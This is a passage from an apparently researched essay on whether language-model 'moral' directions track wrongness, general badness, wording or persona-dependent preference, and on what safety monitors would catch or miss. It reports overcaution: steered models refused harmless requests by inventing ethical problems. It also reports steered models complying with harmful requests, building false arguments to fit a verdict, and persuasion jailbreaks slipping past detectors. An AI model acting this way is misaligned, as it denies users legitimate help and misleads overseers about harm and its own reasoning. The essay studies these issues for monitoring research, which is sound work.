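The heads' share on moral pairs divided by their share on other-norm pairs was 1.00 with the cue word and 0.90 without it. The researchers had chosen these heads for their effect on moral pairs, which favored finding a specifically moral mechanism. The heads also don't depend on the cue word, because without it they still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads.

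With the cue, removing the heads' contribution cut the gap by 23 per cent on moral pairs and 28 per cent on other-norm pairs, compared with 18 and 21 per cent without it. In longer text, 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark of moral judgments, removing the heads cut the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for random heads.

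Even "judgment by any norm" may be too narrow. The heads carried about a fifth more of the effect on other-norm pairs than on descriptive pairs about things. But when the researchers added descriptive pairs about people, such as winning or losing a village raffle, the heads' share without the cue word matched their share on other-norm pairs. Losing a raffle is bad for the loser but breaks no norm.

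### One direction for every verdict

In the study's most relevant test, Liga and colleagues built a direction without any moral examples, using the difference of means between the acceptable and unacceptable versions of other-norm pairs. They added it at the last token, about three quarters of the way through the model, and tested it on pairs they hadn't used to build it. In all 14 models it made the verdicts on moral, other-norm and descriptive phrases more favourable, by 40 to 240 per cent of the gap between the verdicts on a pair's two versions. With a shift of more than 100 per cent, mocking a crying child would get a better verdict than comforting one did before steering.

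The researchers also built separate directions from the moral pairs and from the other-norm pairs. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. If the moral direction has length 1, the part of it at right angles to the other-norm direction has length √(1 − 0.94²) ≈ 0.34 at the highest similarity and √(1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.69 at the lowest. That part could include something specific to morality, but it also contains differences in topic and sampling noise.

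These results support the general-evaluation reading, but they don't rule out an effect on wording alone. The model gives all its verdicts using the same 28 words, so a vector that only made "good" and "right" more likely would also move every kind of verdict. The reply inversion task had a similar problem with the word "No". Liga and colleagues also tested the heads without evaluative words, by having the model choose between options labelled A and B. In that test, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only six models for moral pairs and seven for other-norm pairs. A similar test of the shared direction would show whether it changes what the model treats as better or only which words it uses.

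All these models also received plain text to complete, without a chat template or an assigned role. The shared direction could therefore overlap with a preference vector, which predicts what a model favours in its current role.

### Features that detect the word "morally"

The wording explanation fits sparse autoencoder features much better than it fits the moral-valence direction. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned collection. Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it. Liga and colleagues trained or borrowed 14 of these collections, looked for features that separated moral from neutral prompts, and then checked what those features responded to.

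The supposedly moral features responded mostly to the last word of the prompt. In one collection for Llama-3.2-1B, their average activation was 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally" and 0.007 when the ending was changed to "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" replaced the original ending. The pattern held on the new pairs, where descriptive phrases followed by "is morally" produced 70 to 99 per cent of the activation that moral phrases did. For example, the fragment "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" strongly activates these features, although it describes nothing of moral concern.

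The word's position also matters. Ending the sentence with the synonym "ethically" produced about four fifths of the usual response, but opening it with "Morally speaking" had hardly any effect. A researcher who builds a direction from prompts ending in "is morally" and control prompts ending in "is typically" may therefore get one that detects only the adverb. The autoencoders also captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they may have missed moral features in the models.

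### How much is specific to morality?

The models can identify which norm is at stake. Given five examples and then asked to complete "is a matter of", they favoured the annotators' category for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts. In eight of the smaller models, Liga and colleagues also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates from an intermediate activation which words the model is likely to produce. They found the direction associated with moral words and removed it, or swapped it for the direction of another norm. In seven of the eight models, this shrank the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent, and the gap on other pairs by less or not at all. Something specific to morality therefore affects the verdict, but most of the gap on moral pairs remained after the intervention.

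Some of what looks moral depends on the situation. The researchers wrote "twin" pairs with the same scenario but different victims, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt (a moral violation) or your own (a prudential one). Removing small groups of neurons had weakened moral verdicts in some Llama models, but on the twins it weakened the prudential verdict about as much as the moral one. Still, a classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90 per cent of the time, so the activations carry information about which norm applies.

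*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* offers some evidence on the other side. It finds that directions for five moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty, separate text about moral violations from text about breaches of social convention in all seven base models tested. The separation is modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the two sets of scores overlap a great deal. These results show that the models distinguish moral matters from conventional ones, but the models could still use one general scale to judge how bad either is.

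A small calculation shows why these are separate questions. Suppose a model's activation has three coordinates: general badness, whether the topic is moral, and a specifically moral badness that is 1 only for moral wrongs. Four kinds of text then look like this:

| Text | General badness | Moral topic | Moral badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returning a lost wallet | 0 | 1 | 0 |
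| Interrupting a speaker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting for a turn to speak | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting returning the wallet from theft gives (1, 0, 1), which mixes general badness with moral badness. Subtracting interrupting from theft gives (0, 1, 1), which removes general badness but brings in the topic. To isolate moral badness, a researcher has to subtract one difference from another:

(theft − returning the wallet) − (interrupting − waiting) = (1, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1)

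If the model does not represent moral badness separately from other kinds of badness, the true result is zero, and any direction computed from a real sample will be only noise. The direction therefore has to separate new pairs before anyone names it.

### When moral badness affects grammar and price

If one general scale represented every kind of goodness, an immoral act might make a sentence seem less grammatical, and bad grammar might make an act seem less moral. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) looked for such effects using sentences in which the kinds of value vary independently. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd, each at four levels of grammatical error. In a second set, the same actions occurred near irrelevant objects at four prices, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist.

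Human ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of .05, while Qwen2.5-7B's own ratings had a correlation of .46. Several other open models' ratings were also more strongly correlated than people's. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about funding clean water projects that contains a grammatical mistake. The correlation between its ratings of price and morality was even higher, at .73.

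Cho and colleagues still found a correlation of .40 after choosing sentences that were equally predictable to the model at each level of grammar. The correlation is therefore probably not due only to rarity, which immoral and ungrammatical sentences may share.

Moral content affects the grammar ratings much more than grammar affects the moral ratings. In Gemma-3-27B, the moral ratings had a correlation of .98 with human moral ratings and almost none with grammar, while the grammar ratings had a correlation of .80 with human grammar ratings and .40 with human moral ratings. This counts against the broadest version of the general-evaluation reading, in which badness of any kind raises the score. It doesn't conflict with the 14-model study, which tested neither grammar nor price.

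Whether grammar affects the internal moral scores depends on the model and the layer. Along the morality direction in Qwen2.5-7B, grammar had a significant effect at about half of the layers tested, including layer 11, where its effect was clearer than that of morality. It had no significant effect at layer 21, where the moral and grammatical scores were most strongly correlated. In Gemma-2-9B, grammar had a significant effect at only 3 of 41 layers, about as many as expected by chance.

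Cho and colleagues then intervened on the morality direction while the models rated grammar and price. Ordinary ablation had no reliable effect, so they subtracted the component twice:

h′ = h − 2(h·v)v

If v has length 1, the new score is s − 2s = −s, so the intervention reverses the moral score rather than removing it. In Qwen2.5-7B, applying it at middle layers brought the grammar ratings closer to human ones and raised the correlation between rated and actual price from .20 to as much as .55. But it also lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from .92 to .68.

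It is a little surprising that a reversal helps at all. Suppose a grammar rating is g + ks, where g is the real quality of the grammar, s is the moral score and k is how strongly the moral score leaks into the rating. Reversing s gives g − ks, which is just as distorted if g and s are uncorrelated. The improvement makes more sense if moral information reaches the rating by two routes, with strengths k₁ and k₂, and the intervention reverses only the first. The total leak then changes from k₁ + k₂ to k₂ − k₁, which is close to zero when the two are similar. If so, the intervention works by offsetting one error with another, and the best strength would have to be found separately for each model and layer.

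In many of the strongest models in the study, grammar ratings had little correlation with human moral ratings. The correlation was .07 for GPT-5.4 and .06 for Claude Opus 4.6, close to the human figure, but .56 for the older GPT-3.5. A low correlation between ratings doesn't show that the internal directions are separate, however, and Cho and colleagues couldn't inspect the activations of closed models.

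### False alarms and side effects

A monitor for immoral requests that relies on a general-evaluation score will also flag rude messages and reckless plans. A request for help with a blunt resignation letter, or with a desert hike without enough water, would score toward the bad end even though neither is immoral. Raising the threshold would remove some of these false alarms, but the monitor would then miss mild wrongs that score no higher than serious rudeness. The 14-model study measured verdicts on short phrases, so the rate of these errors in real traffic is unknown.

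False alarms from wording are better documented. Besides the OR-Bench results, Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts. Bad grammar is a smaller worry for a moral monitor because it had little effect on the moral ratings, but a developer should still test for its effect at the layer the monitor uses, especially if many users write in a second language.

Steering meant to change a model's moral judgments also changes its other judgments. Suppose a company steers its model to judge fraud more harshly, using a direction like the shared one in the 14-model study. The model may then also judge clumsy essays, risky budgets and poor harvests more harshly. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steering along directions for moral concerns also shifted the models' answers about political ideology and personal values, even though those directions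 had a built-in control for social norms.

### Controls for wording and general evaluation

A researcher who wants to call a direction a wrongness direction needs to test it on texts where wrongness varies separately from wording and from other kinds of badness:

| Test | Reading it challenges | What a wrongness direction should do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless texts with the same sentence form and alarming words | Wording | Still separate them |
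| The same content as a request, a statement and a paraphrase, with the same final token | Wording | Give similar scores if the wrongness is the same |
| The word "morally" removed from moral texts and added to neutral ones | Wording | Follow the content |
| A text-only classifier with the same training data, tested on new types of prompt | Wording | Beat it clearly |
| Rude, imprudent, ugly and badly reasoned examples, as severe as the moral ones | General evaluation | Score them near acceptable texts |
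| Good and bad luck, with nobody at fault | General evaluation | Give similar scores to both |
| Grammar and price varied independently of morality | General evaluation | Stay the same |
| Steering, followed by questions about manners, prudence, quality and price | General evaluation | Leave those answers mostly unchanged |

Differences in severity can make a general-evaluation score look specifically moral. If the moral examples are murders and the etiquette examples are interruptions, the score will separate them because murder is worse. Liga and colleagues had annotators rate how much worse the worse version of each pair was. When they compared pairs with equal ratings, the heads' shares on moral and other-norm pairs stayed close.

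The choice of comparison prompts can also make a component look specific to morality. On the original pairs, nearly every attention head had a larger raw effect on moral prompts than on neutral ones, and the difference was statistically significant for 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B. But the neutral prompts also differed from the moral ones in their final words and answer lists. When the researchers instead used pairs about other norms, with the same ending and answer words as the moral pairs, the average raw effect was almost the same for both kinds of pair.

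Selection causes a similar illusion, because components chosen for their response to one set of moral examples will tend to respond more strongly to moral examples in general. Liga and colleagues therefore split both the moral pairs and the other-norm pairs in half, and chose one set of heads using half of each kind. With the cue word, the heads chosen on moral pairs responded more strongly to the remaining moral pairs than to other-norm pairs, by a ratio of 1.04. For the heads chosen on other-norm pairs, the equivalent ratio in favour of other-norm pairs was 1.01. Without the cue word, the ratios were 0.99 and 1.12, so the heads chosen for morality were, if anything, less specialised.

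## Could the direction track what the model favours in its current role?

A chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless will usually choose to write a birthday poem over a blackmail note. A direction that tracks how much the model favours a task could therefore be mistaken for a moral-valence direction. Matching the wording of the harmful and harmless examples wouldn't distinguish the two, because the model would still favour the harmless version.

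To test whether the direction tracks what the model favours in its current role, researchers have to change what the model favours while keeping the task the same. The easiest way is to give the model another character to play.

### Evaluative and descriptive representations

A descriptive representation encodes what something is like, for instance that a task is a maths problem or that it would hurt somebody. An evaluative representation encodes how good or bad the thing is from the system's own standpoint, and helps determine what the system does. Two diners who agree on every fact about a plate of oysters can still evaluate it differently, so that only one of them wants it.

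If the direction tracks wrongness, the score is descriptive. A model could represent fraud as wrong much as it represents arsenic as poisonous, whichever character it is playing. If the direction instead tracks what the model favours in its current role, the score is evaluative and should change when the character does.

A score that predicts a model's choices could still be descriptive. If a model likes maths problems, a probe that detects maths will predict many of its choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early report by Oscar Gilg, proposes testing the probe in a new context that changes which tasks the model prefers. A descriptive probe should fail to predict the new choices, while an evaluative one should follow the change.

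### Fitting a preference vector

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, the later paper by Gilg and three colleagues, applies this test to Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The tasks came from five collections, which include real user requests, competition maths and harmful requests. The researchers showed the model two tasks at a time and told it to choose one and complete it. They then gave each task a utility μ that fitted the choices as well as possible:

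P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Two tasks with equal utilities each win half the time, a task one unit ahead wins about 84 per cent of the time, and a task two units ahead wins about 98 per cent.

The formula assumes that the choices are coherent. If a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no utilities could fit those choices, because μ_A would have to be greater than itself. *Incoherent Values?* tests models for such cycles and finds that the models are not yet fully coherent. A fitted utility may therefore average over some inconsistent choices. The averages are at least stable, since three repeat runs in Gilg's early report gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

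Next, the researchers gave the model each task by itself, recorded the activation around the end of the user's turn, and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from it. The probe's direction is the preference vector. A high score means the model favours the task, so the sign is opposite to that of a moral-valence direction.

The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.95 in Qwen. To find out how much a plain description of the task would explain, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns text into vectors but doesn't choose between tasks. The original probe did better in both models, and its lead grew on topics missing from the training data. The comparison is demanding because the second probe learned from the same utilities, so it may have picked up some evaluation too.

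### The same task for a different character

In the most precise test, Gilg and colleagues changed only the last sentence of a ten-sentence biography, so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a subject, and compared the scores of 50 tasks under the two versions. The score of the task about that subject shifted the most in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

Other prompts set two preferences against each other, for example by telling the model that it loves maths but finds cheese tedious, then giving it a maths problem about cheese. The change in the score correlated at 0.88 with the change in how often the model chose the task. These cases also count against the self-prediction reading, because a model has no reason to refuse a maths problem about cheese, whether or not it likes cheese.

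These shifts are weaker evidence that the score is evaluative, because the prompt changes along with the preference. A descriptive feature such as "this task suits the character in the prompt" would produce the same shifts. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

For morality, the most important test used an "evil" persona, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. The researchers paired harmful requests with harmless rewrites and subtracted the average score of the harmless items from that of the harmful ones. In Gemma, the difference was −4.52 for the default Assistant and +1.15 for the evil persona. The harmful items moved from the disfavoured to the favoured side, although they were as harmful as before. If the score represented only wrongness, the difference would have stayed negative.

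The reversal is incomplete, and there are two ways to explain that. Suppose the difference has a part p that follows the character's preference and a part q that follows harm whatever the character. If the evil persona likes harm as much as the Assistant dislikes it, then

−p − q = −4.52 and p − q = 1.15

which gives p ≈ 2.8 and q ≈ 1.7. On these numbers, more than a third of the Assistant's score difference would come from a fixed representation of harm. But the evil persona may simply like harm less than the Assistant dislikes it, in which case q could be zero. That is plausible, since Gemma sometimes refuses to play the character at all.

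The score depends on the role in both Gemma and Qwen, but the sign flip appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the score at the end of a reply they had supplied for the model. At the end of the user's message, the difference shrank toward zero in both models without changing sign. A persona called Aura, which believes it has experiences but has no taste for cruelty, reduced the difference without reversing it.

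### Steering the choice

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. They did this at layer 23 of Gemma for 150 pairs of tasks. Across the range of strengths, the probability that the model chose a given task went from about 0.01 to 0.99. When they steered only one of the two tasks, the probability moved by about 0.5 in total. They chose the strongest setting after seeing the results, so the two extremes are exploratory.

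The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. In Gilg's early report, steering with a vector from layer 31 moved choices by only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model had no strong preference. In the later work, steering was effective between layers 17 and 26 but had almost no effect above layer 35, even though a probe could still detect the preference there. By that depth, the model has apparently already used the information.

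Steering failed in Qwen. At the layer where the probe predicted utilities best, steering moved the probability by 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and making the push up to 40 times stronger didn't help much. The experiment covered only ten pairs. Qwen-3.5-122B also sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, which tends to make steering at a single layer less effective. The vector predicts well in both models, but has been shown to cause choices only in Gemma.

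Even Gemma made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs when Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from every token, and removing a random direction changed more choices. They suggest that the model computes its choice along many directions at once. They claim to have found a direction that predicts and steers preferences, but not that it is the only one.

### Refusals and invented ethical problems

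Researchers looking for a wrongness direction could easily mistake this vector for one. Positive steering made Gemma comply with many harmful requests it had previously refused, and negative steering made it refuse some harmless ones.

The vector also affected whether the model reported ethical problems. Gilg and colleagues wrote long business requests with a real problem buried in each, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. They paired each request with a harmless version in which a routine detail replaced the problem. Positive steering on the words that described the problem suppressed the warning the model would otherwise have given. Negative steering on the corresponding words in the harmless versions made the model report ethical problems in 49 per cent of cases, compared with none without steering. When the researchers instead steered a neutral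 passage of similar length elsewhere in the request, the rate was 2 per cent.

A wrongness direction would explain these warnings, since making a routine detail seem wrong should lead the model to warn about it. The vector's effects on ordinary conversation are harder to explain that way. With negative steering, Gemma refused harmless requests, citing made-up safety concerns. With positive steering, it sometimes refused because it treated the work as beneath it. Asked to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, it answered 0 at one extreme and 12 at the other. Disdain for a dull task has nothing to do with harm, and a plain refusal direction shouldn't produce refusals at both extremes.

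The effect also depends on the character. Under the evil persona, positive steering raised a judge's rating of the model's evilness from 3.14 to 4.9 on prompts that gave it nothing to refuse, while the default Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. The vector seems to strengthen whatever the current character is inclined to do, because if it contained fixed moral content, steering should have moved both characters toward it. The invented ethical problems may be the Assistant's usual way of justifying dislike.

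### Could the vector be mere compliance?

A prompt specifies each character's preferences, and the vector may only make the model follow that prompt more closely. This would explain why the evil persona became more evil, and it would make talk of preferences misleading.

Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make a character act against its prompt. When they added the vector to the words of a helpful task, the evil persona chose that task over a harmful one. If the vector worked by making the model comply more with its prompt, it would have pushed the persona toward the harmful task, whichever task they steered. The vector also changed the choices and attitudes of the Assistant, which has no persona prompt to comply with.

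The researchers' other arguments are more indirect. Steering worked nearly as well when the persona prompt came in an earlier message. When prompts contained conflicting preferences, they didn't specify which should win, yet the score matched the model's actual choice. The probe's training data also contained no persona prompts, though the researchers accept that this gives a reason to doubt the compliance account but doesn't test it.

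They also tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had acquired a character through fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, and so needed no persona prompt. A probe from the original model predicted the preferences of all eleven characters better than the original model's own preferences did. However, the researchers used the best-performing layer for each character, which inflates the results, and the correlation for a secretly malicious character was only 0.25.

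In a more thorough fine-tuning experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist and found that preference probes barely transferred between the sadist and the Assistant. Each probe predicted its own character's preferences well, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. But the Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had one of 0.05 with the Assistant's. After training, the model apparently represented the sadist's preferences differently from the Assistant's. Steering and transfer both failed in the larger model, so perhaps smaller models use one representation for different characters because they have less room for separate ones.

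These results make simple compliance unlikely, at least in Gemma. The model might still choose a task because steering makes it stand out, though that alone would not obviously explain the disdain or the made-up safety concerns.

### Directions built from moral labels

It is perhaps unsurprising that a probe trained on preferences follows preferences. The harder question is whether a direction built from moral examples also changes with the role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained such a direction on yes-or-no questions about ethics. They read the activation while Gemma-3-27B processed each possible answer, and measured how well the direction separated ethical answers from unethical ones:

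margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

In this formula, φ is the score, q is a question, and a⁺ and a⁻ are its ethical and unethical answers. The margin was clearly positive at first. The researchers then told the model that it was opposite day and to answer everything with the reverse of the truth. After a couple of example answers, the margin was negative, so the unethical answers now had the "ethical" scores. A direction for factual truth flipped in the same way.

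Lampinen and colleagues suggest that these directions track which behaviour is correct in the present context. Before the instruction, the ethical answer was also the correct one. The team made the truth direction more robust by adding opposite-day examples to its training data, but it still flipped on relevant questions during role play. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, it flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Stories that were plainly fiction had much less effect, which suggests that playing a part affects the direction more than reading about one. Similarly, many of the probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) failed to flag falsehoods when a model played a character such as a conspiracy theorist.

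The ethics result comes from a single artificial prompt, and the researchers didn't repeat the robust training for ethics. The result does show that moral labels don't guarantee a role-independent direction. A direction trained on ethical questions in several roles might depend less on the role.

### The valence-assent axis

On opposite day the model has no task to choose, but the answer it endorses changes. Endorsing an answer may have something in common with favouring a task. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) propose that models use one direction for both, which they call the valence-assent axis. Valence means how good something is, and assent means agreement that a claim is true.

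To find it, they asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They chose 134 statements that the model supported about as often as it opposed, recorded the activation at the last token, and took the line along which these activations varied most. They repeated this with ratings from 0 to 9 and selected layer 28, where the lines from the two formats were most similar. The line accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation at that layer, and a statement's position along it correlated with the model's choice at 0.89.

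Steering along the axis also changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be. In one version, the possible answers were the letters M and N, so steering can't have worked just by making words like "good" more likely. Steering also shifted choices within pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on pairs such as "apple" and "banana".

The link with truth came from claims about the alphabet, such as that "a" comes before "b". Lu and colleagues found a separate truth axis for these claims, then scored the claims along both that axis and the goodness axis. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.995, but the axes were not the same direction, as their similarity was only 0.64.

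Both numbers can be right because the claims differ from one another in only a few ways. Suppose every activation lies on the line t(1, 1), where t is large for claims the model accepts and small for those it rejects. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but they give every claim the same score, t. The similarity of 0.64 is still far above what chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions. It ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across the eight models the researchers tested, so the goodness and truth directions overlap substantially but are not identical.

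The axis may also track what the model accepts as true rather than what is true. In Qwen2.5-3B, it separated claims the model called right from those it called wrong with an AUROC of 0.999, but it separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.72. In Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 1.00 and 0.71. The axis in these two models tracks what the model accepts, including its mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception, at 0.94 for its own answers and 0.999 for the truth.

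Steering along the axis affected the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When Lu and colleagues steered the model toward the wrong answer and told it to reason first, it often produced a consistent argument from false premises. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed the differences between the animals when steered toward "no" and their shared classification when steered toward "yes". In all eight models, stronger steering made such arguments more common.

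Lu and colleagues conclude that the model constructs reasons to fit its verdict. But they steered the whole sequence of tokens, so the steering could have pushed each step of the reasoning separately, without any prior verdict. Either way, an explanation in moral terms is poor evidence that a moral representation caused the answer. Gemma may have found ethical problems in harmless requests because it was pushed toward disapproval and then produced reasons for it.

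The researchers didn't vary the model's role, so the axis could equally represent a general evaluation, like the one that links moral, grammatical and economic value in Cho and colleagues' experiments. Repeating the alphabet and value questions under several personas would help show whether the axis tracks what the model favours in its current role or this general evaluation.

### Whose preference, and preference for what?

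Berg and Kaiser's experiments complicate the idea that such a score belongs to the character the model is playing. They steered a model along their good-versus-bad direction while it processed its visits to one of two meaningless "zones", then turned the steering off and asked it to choose which zone to continue in. Even when the text was identical, five of seven models tended to choose the zone where they had been steered positively. The effect was not robust in Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-32B.

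When the text described visits to the zone by a woman called Maya, steering moved the model's own choice by about as much as before. It also moved the model's predictions about Sam, who had been to neither zone. If steering had created a personal liking, its effect should have depended on who visited the zone. Instead, it seems to have made the model treat the zone itself as good for anyone who might choose it. This is closer to a general evaluation than to one character's taste, and suggests a direction can drive choices without being specific to a role.

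The link between this direction and choice seems to come from training done after the base model. In the OLMo-2-32B family, the direction was nearly the same in the base and finished models, but it hardly affected the base model's choices. Most of the effect appeared during preference optimisation, the stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Finding a good-versus-bad direction in a base model therefore doesn't show that the model acts on it.

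Other directions look evaluative but concern the model's own progress. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) had Qwen3-8B process games in which a player guesses a hidden rule, and compared its activations before and after a successful guess. Activations along the resulting direction are higher for correct code than for scrambled code. Steering toward the low end makes the model express self-doubt and change its approach.

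When the researchers trained the model to prefer a particular word, that word's score rose in the model's own answers but not in the user's list of options. Raising the score of an option in the list didn't make the model choose it. The axis therefore seems to measure how well the model's answer is going rather than how desirable an option is. By contrast, steering with Gemma's preference vector on the words of a task does make the model choose that task. If we don't know what a good-versus-bad direction measures, a low score on it could just mean that the model has lost confidence in its answer.

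### What a preference score is good for

If a direction follows the preference reading, its score can show what the current role favours before the model acts. Gilg and colleagues compared seven characters in Gemma, training a probe on one character and testing it on another. In all 42 pairings, the probe predicted the second character's preferences better than the first character's preferences did. If the probe suddenly scored requests to mislead customers as attractive to a bank's chatbot, the bank would have reason to think the chatbot had slipped into another character, even if its replies were still polite. But transfer to the fine-tuned sadist was near zero, so an ordinary score offers little reassurance about a model whose character has changed through training.

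The score doesn't reliably show whether an act is right or wrong. For the evil persona, a high score may mark the tasks that the developer most wants to prevent. Harmless tasks may score low, since naming three kinds of renewable energy is among that persona's least preferred tasks. For a persona devoted to mathematics, one of the least preferred tasks was a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends.

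Keeping the model in its usual Assistant role removes the largest reversals, but the score still mixes moral objections with ordinary dislikes. To interpret a low score as moral disapproval, a developer would have to show that harmful tasks score lower than harmless tasks that the Assistant disfavours just as much. If the direction tracked only preference, both kinds of task would score the same.

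## What would a monitor catch and miss under each reading?

A monitor computes the score for each incoming request and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The operator can then block the request, send it to a human reviewer or run a slower and more reliable check. What an alarm means, and which harmful requests pass without one, depends on what the score measures:

| If the score measures | An alarm means | Harmful requests that pass without an alarm |
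|---|---|---|
| The coming refusal | The model is about to decline | Those the model is about to answer |
| Wrongness | The model represents the content as wrong | Those whose harm the model doesn't recognise, or sincerely approves of |
| Badness by any standard | The content is immoral, rude, reckless or bad in some other way | Mild wrongs that score no higher than ordinary rudeness |
| What the current role favours | The character dislikes the task | Those the character likes |
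| Wording | The request resembles the bad examples | Those in innocent language |

### Forecasting refusals

An operator who forecasts a refusal learns of it a few seconds before the reply would show it. A service can then stop the model before it writes a long apology, and a developer can estimate how often a model would refuse a million harmless requests without generating the replies. But reviewers most need to see the harmful requests that the model answers, and a monitor that correctly forecasts refusals would not flag those.

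Forecasting the type of reply a model will give doesn't require a direction. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) took the log-probabilities of every possible first token of the reply as a vector, and classified each chat by its three nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Their roughly 3,000 chats fell into four classes: refusals, replies to thanks, replies to greetings, and ordinary conversation. Accuracy ranged from 97.4 to 99.8 per cent across seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which only the 20 most likely tokens are available. For models that reason before answering, they inserted an empty reasoning passage, so the forecast is of what the model would answer without reasoning first.

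These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Kainan and Zychlinski labelled the chats by where the prompts came from, so prompts from a collection of harmful requests counted as refusals whether or not the model refused them. The sample is again mostly harmful requests that models refuse and harmless ones that they answer.

Most of the ordinary chats that landed near the refusals were requests with something missing, such as an instruction to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence below it. In another test, the researchers asked for a Black Forest cake recipe with and without a system prompt that forbade the model to give one, and the prohibition moved the request toward the refusals. None of these requests is harmful, so the signal tracks declining for any reason, as we would expect under the self-prediction reading.

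*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a paper on needless refusals, uses a simpler measure. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed set S of refusal phrases:

P(refuse | x) = Σ P(y | x), for every phrase y in S

The set includes "I cannot", but also "No," and "It is not recommended to". If someone asks whether a dog can eat chocolate, a helpful answer could start with either of the last two, but this measure would count it as a refusal.

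Forecasts are less accurate on a harder test. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, predicted refusals from activations and visible text before the model had replied. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.935, but with a threshold chosen to allow 5 per cent false alarms, it detected only 72 per cent of the refusals. Allowing 10 per cent raised this to 78 per cent.

Researchers can also ask the model to predict whether it will refuse a request, as in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026). The model also rates the request's harm from 1 to 5. The researchers then make the same request in a fresh conversation and record the reply. Their 300 basic requests cover ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, from safe educational questions to clearly harmful demands. Any refusal monitor could use this design, because it records the harm level and the reply separately.

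### Latent Guard

A wrongness monitor has to keep working when the model answers a request. Latent Guard, the detector from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, checks whether the model's activation at the end of the instruction is closer to the cluster for harmful requests or the one for harmless requests. If it is closer to the harmful cluster, the operator can cut off the reply.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. They tested both on three types of successful jailbreak (added strings of text, persuasion and prompt templates), plain harmful requests that the models had answered, and harmless requests that the models had refused. Latent Guard was strongest at detecting persuasion jailbreaks and at recognising needlessly refused requests as harmless. On persuasion prompts that had worked on Qwen2,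 it was 75 per cent accurate, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3. Zhao and colleagues describe Latent Guard as competitive overall and better in some cases.

Every persuasion prompt in the test is harmful, so 75 per cent accuracy means Latent Guard missed a quarter of them. This accuracy figure doesn't measure false alarms, since a guard that flagged every request would score 100 per cent. The needlessly refused requests test for false alarms, but they are unusual, so an operator would still need to know the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

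Latent Guard should do worse on jailbreaks that lower the harm signal, as PAIR and CodeAttack did in Chua and colleagues' tests. It has an advantage over a refusal forecaster when somebody fine-tunes a model to accept harmful instructions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that this training hardly changed the harm signal. The forecaster would correctly predict that the fine-tuned model will answer, and so raise no alarm.

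In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues criticize leading guard models for using only the last layer. Their newer detector, SIREN, uses linear probes to pick out safety-related neurons in several layers, then combines them with a different weight for each layer.

### Ten thousand requests

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The model refuses 80 of the harmful requests and 50 of the harmless ones.

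Even a perfect refusal forecast, which flags 130 requests, misses all 20 harmful requests that the model answers.

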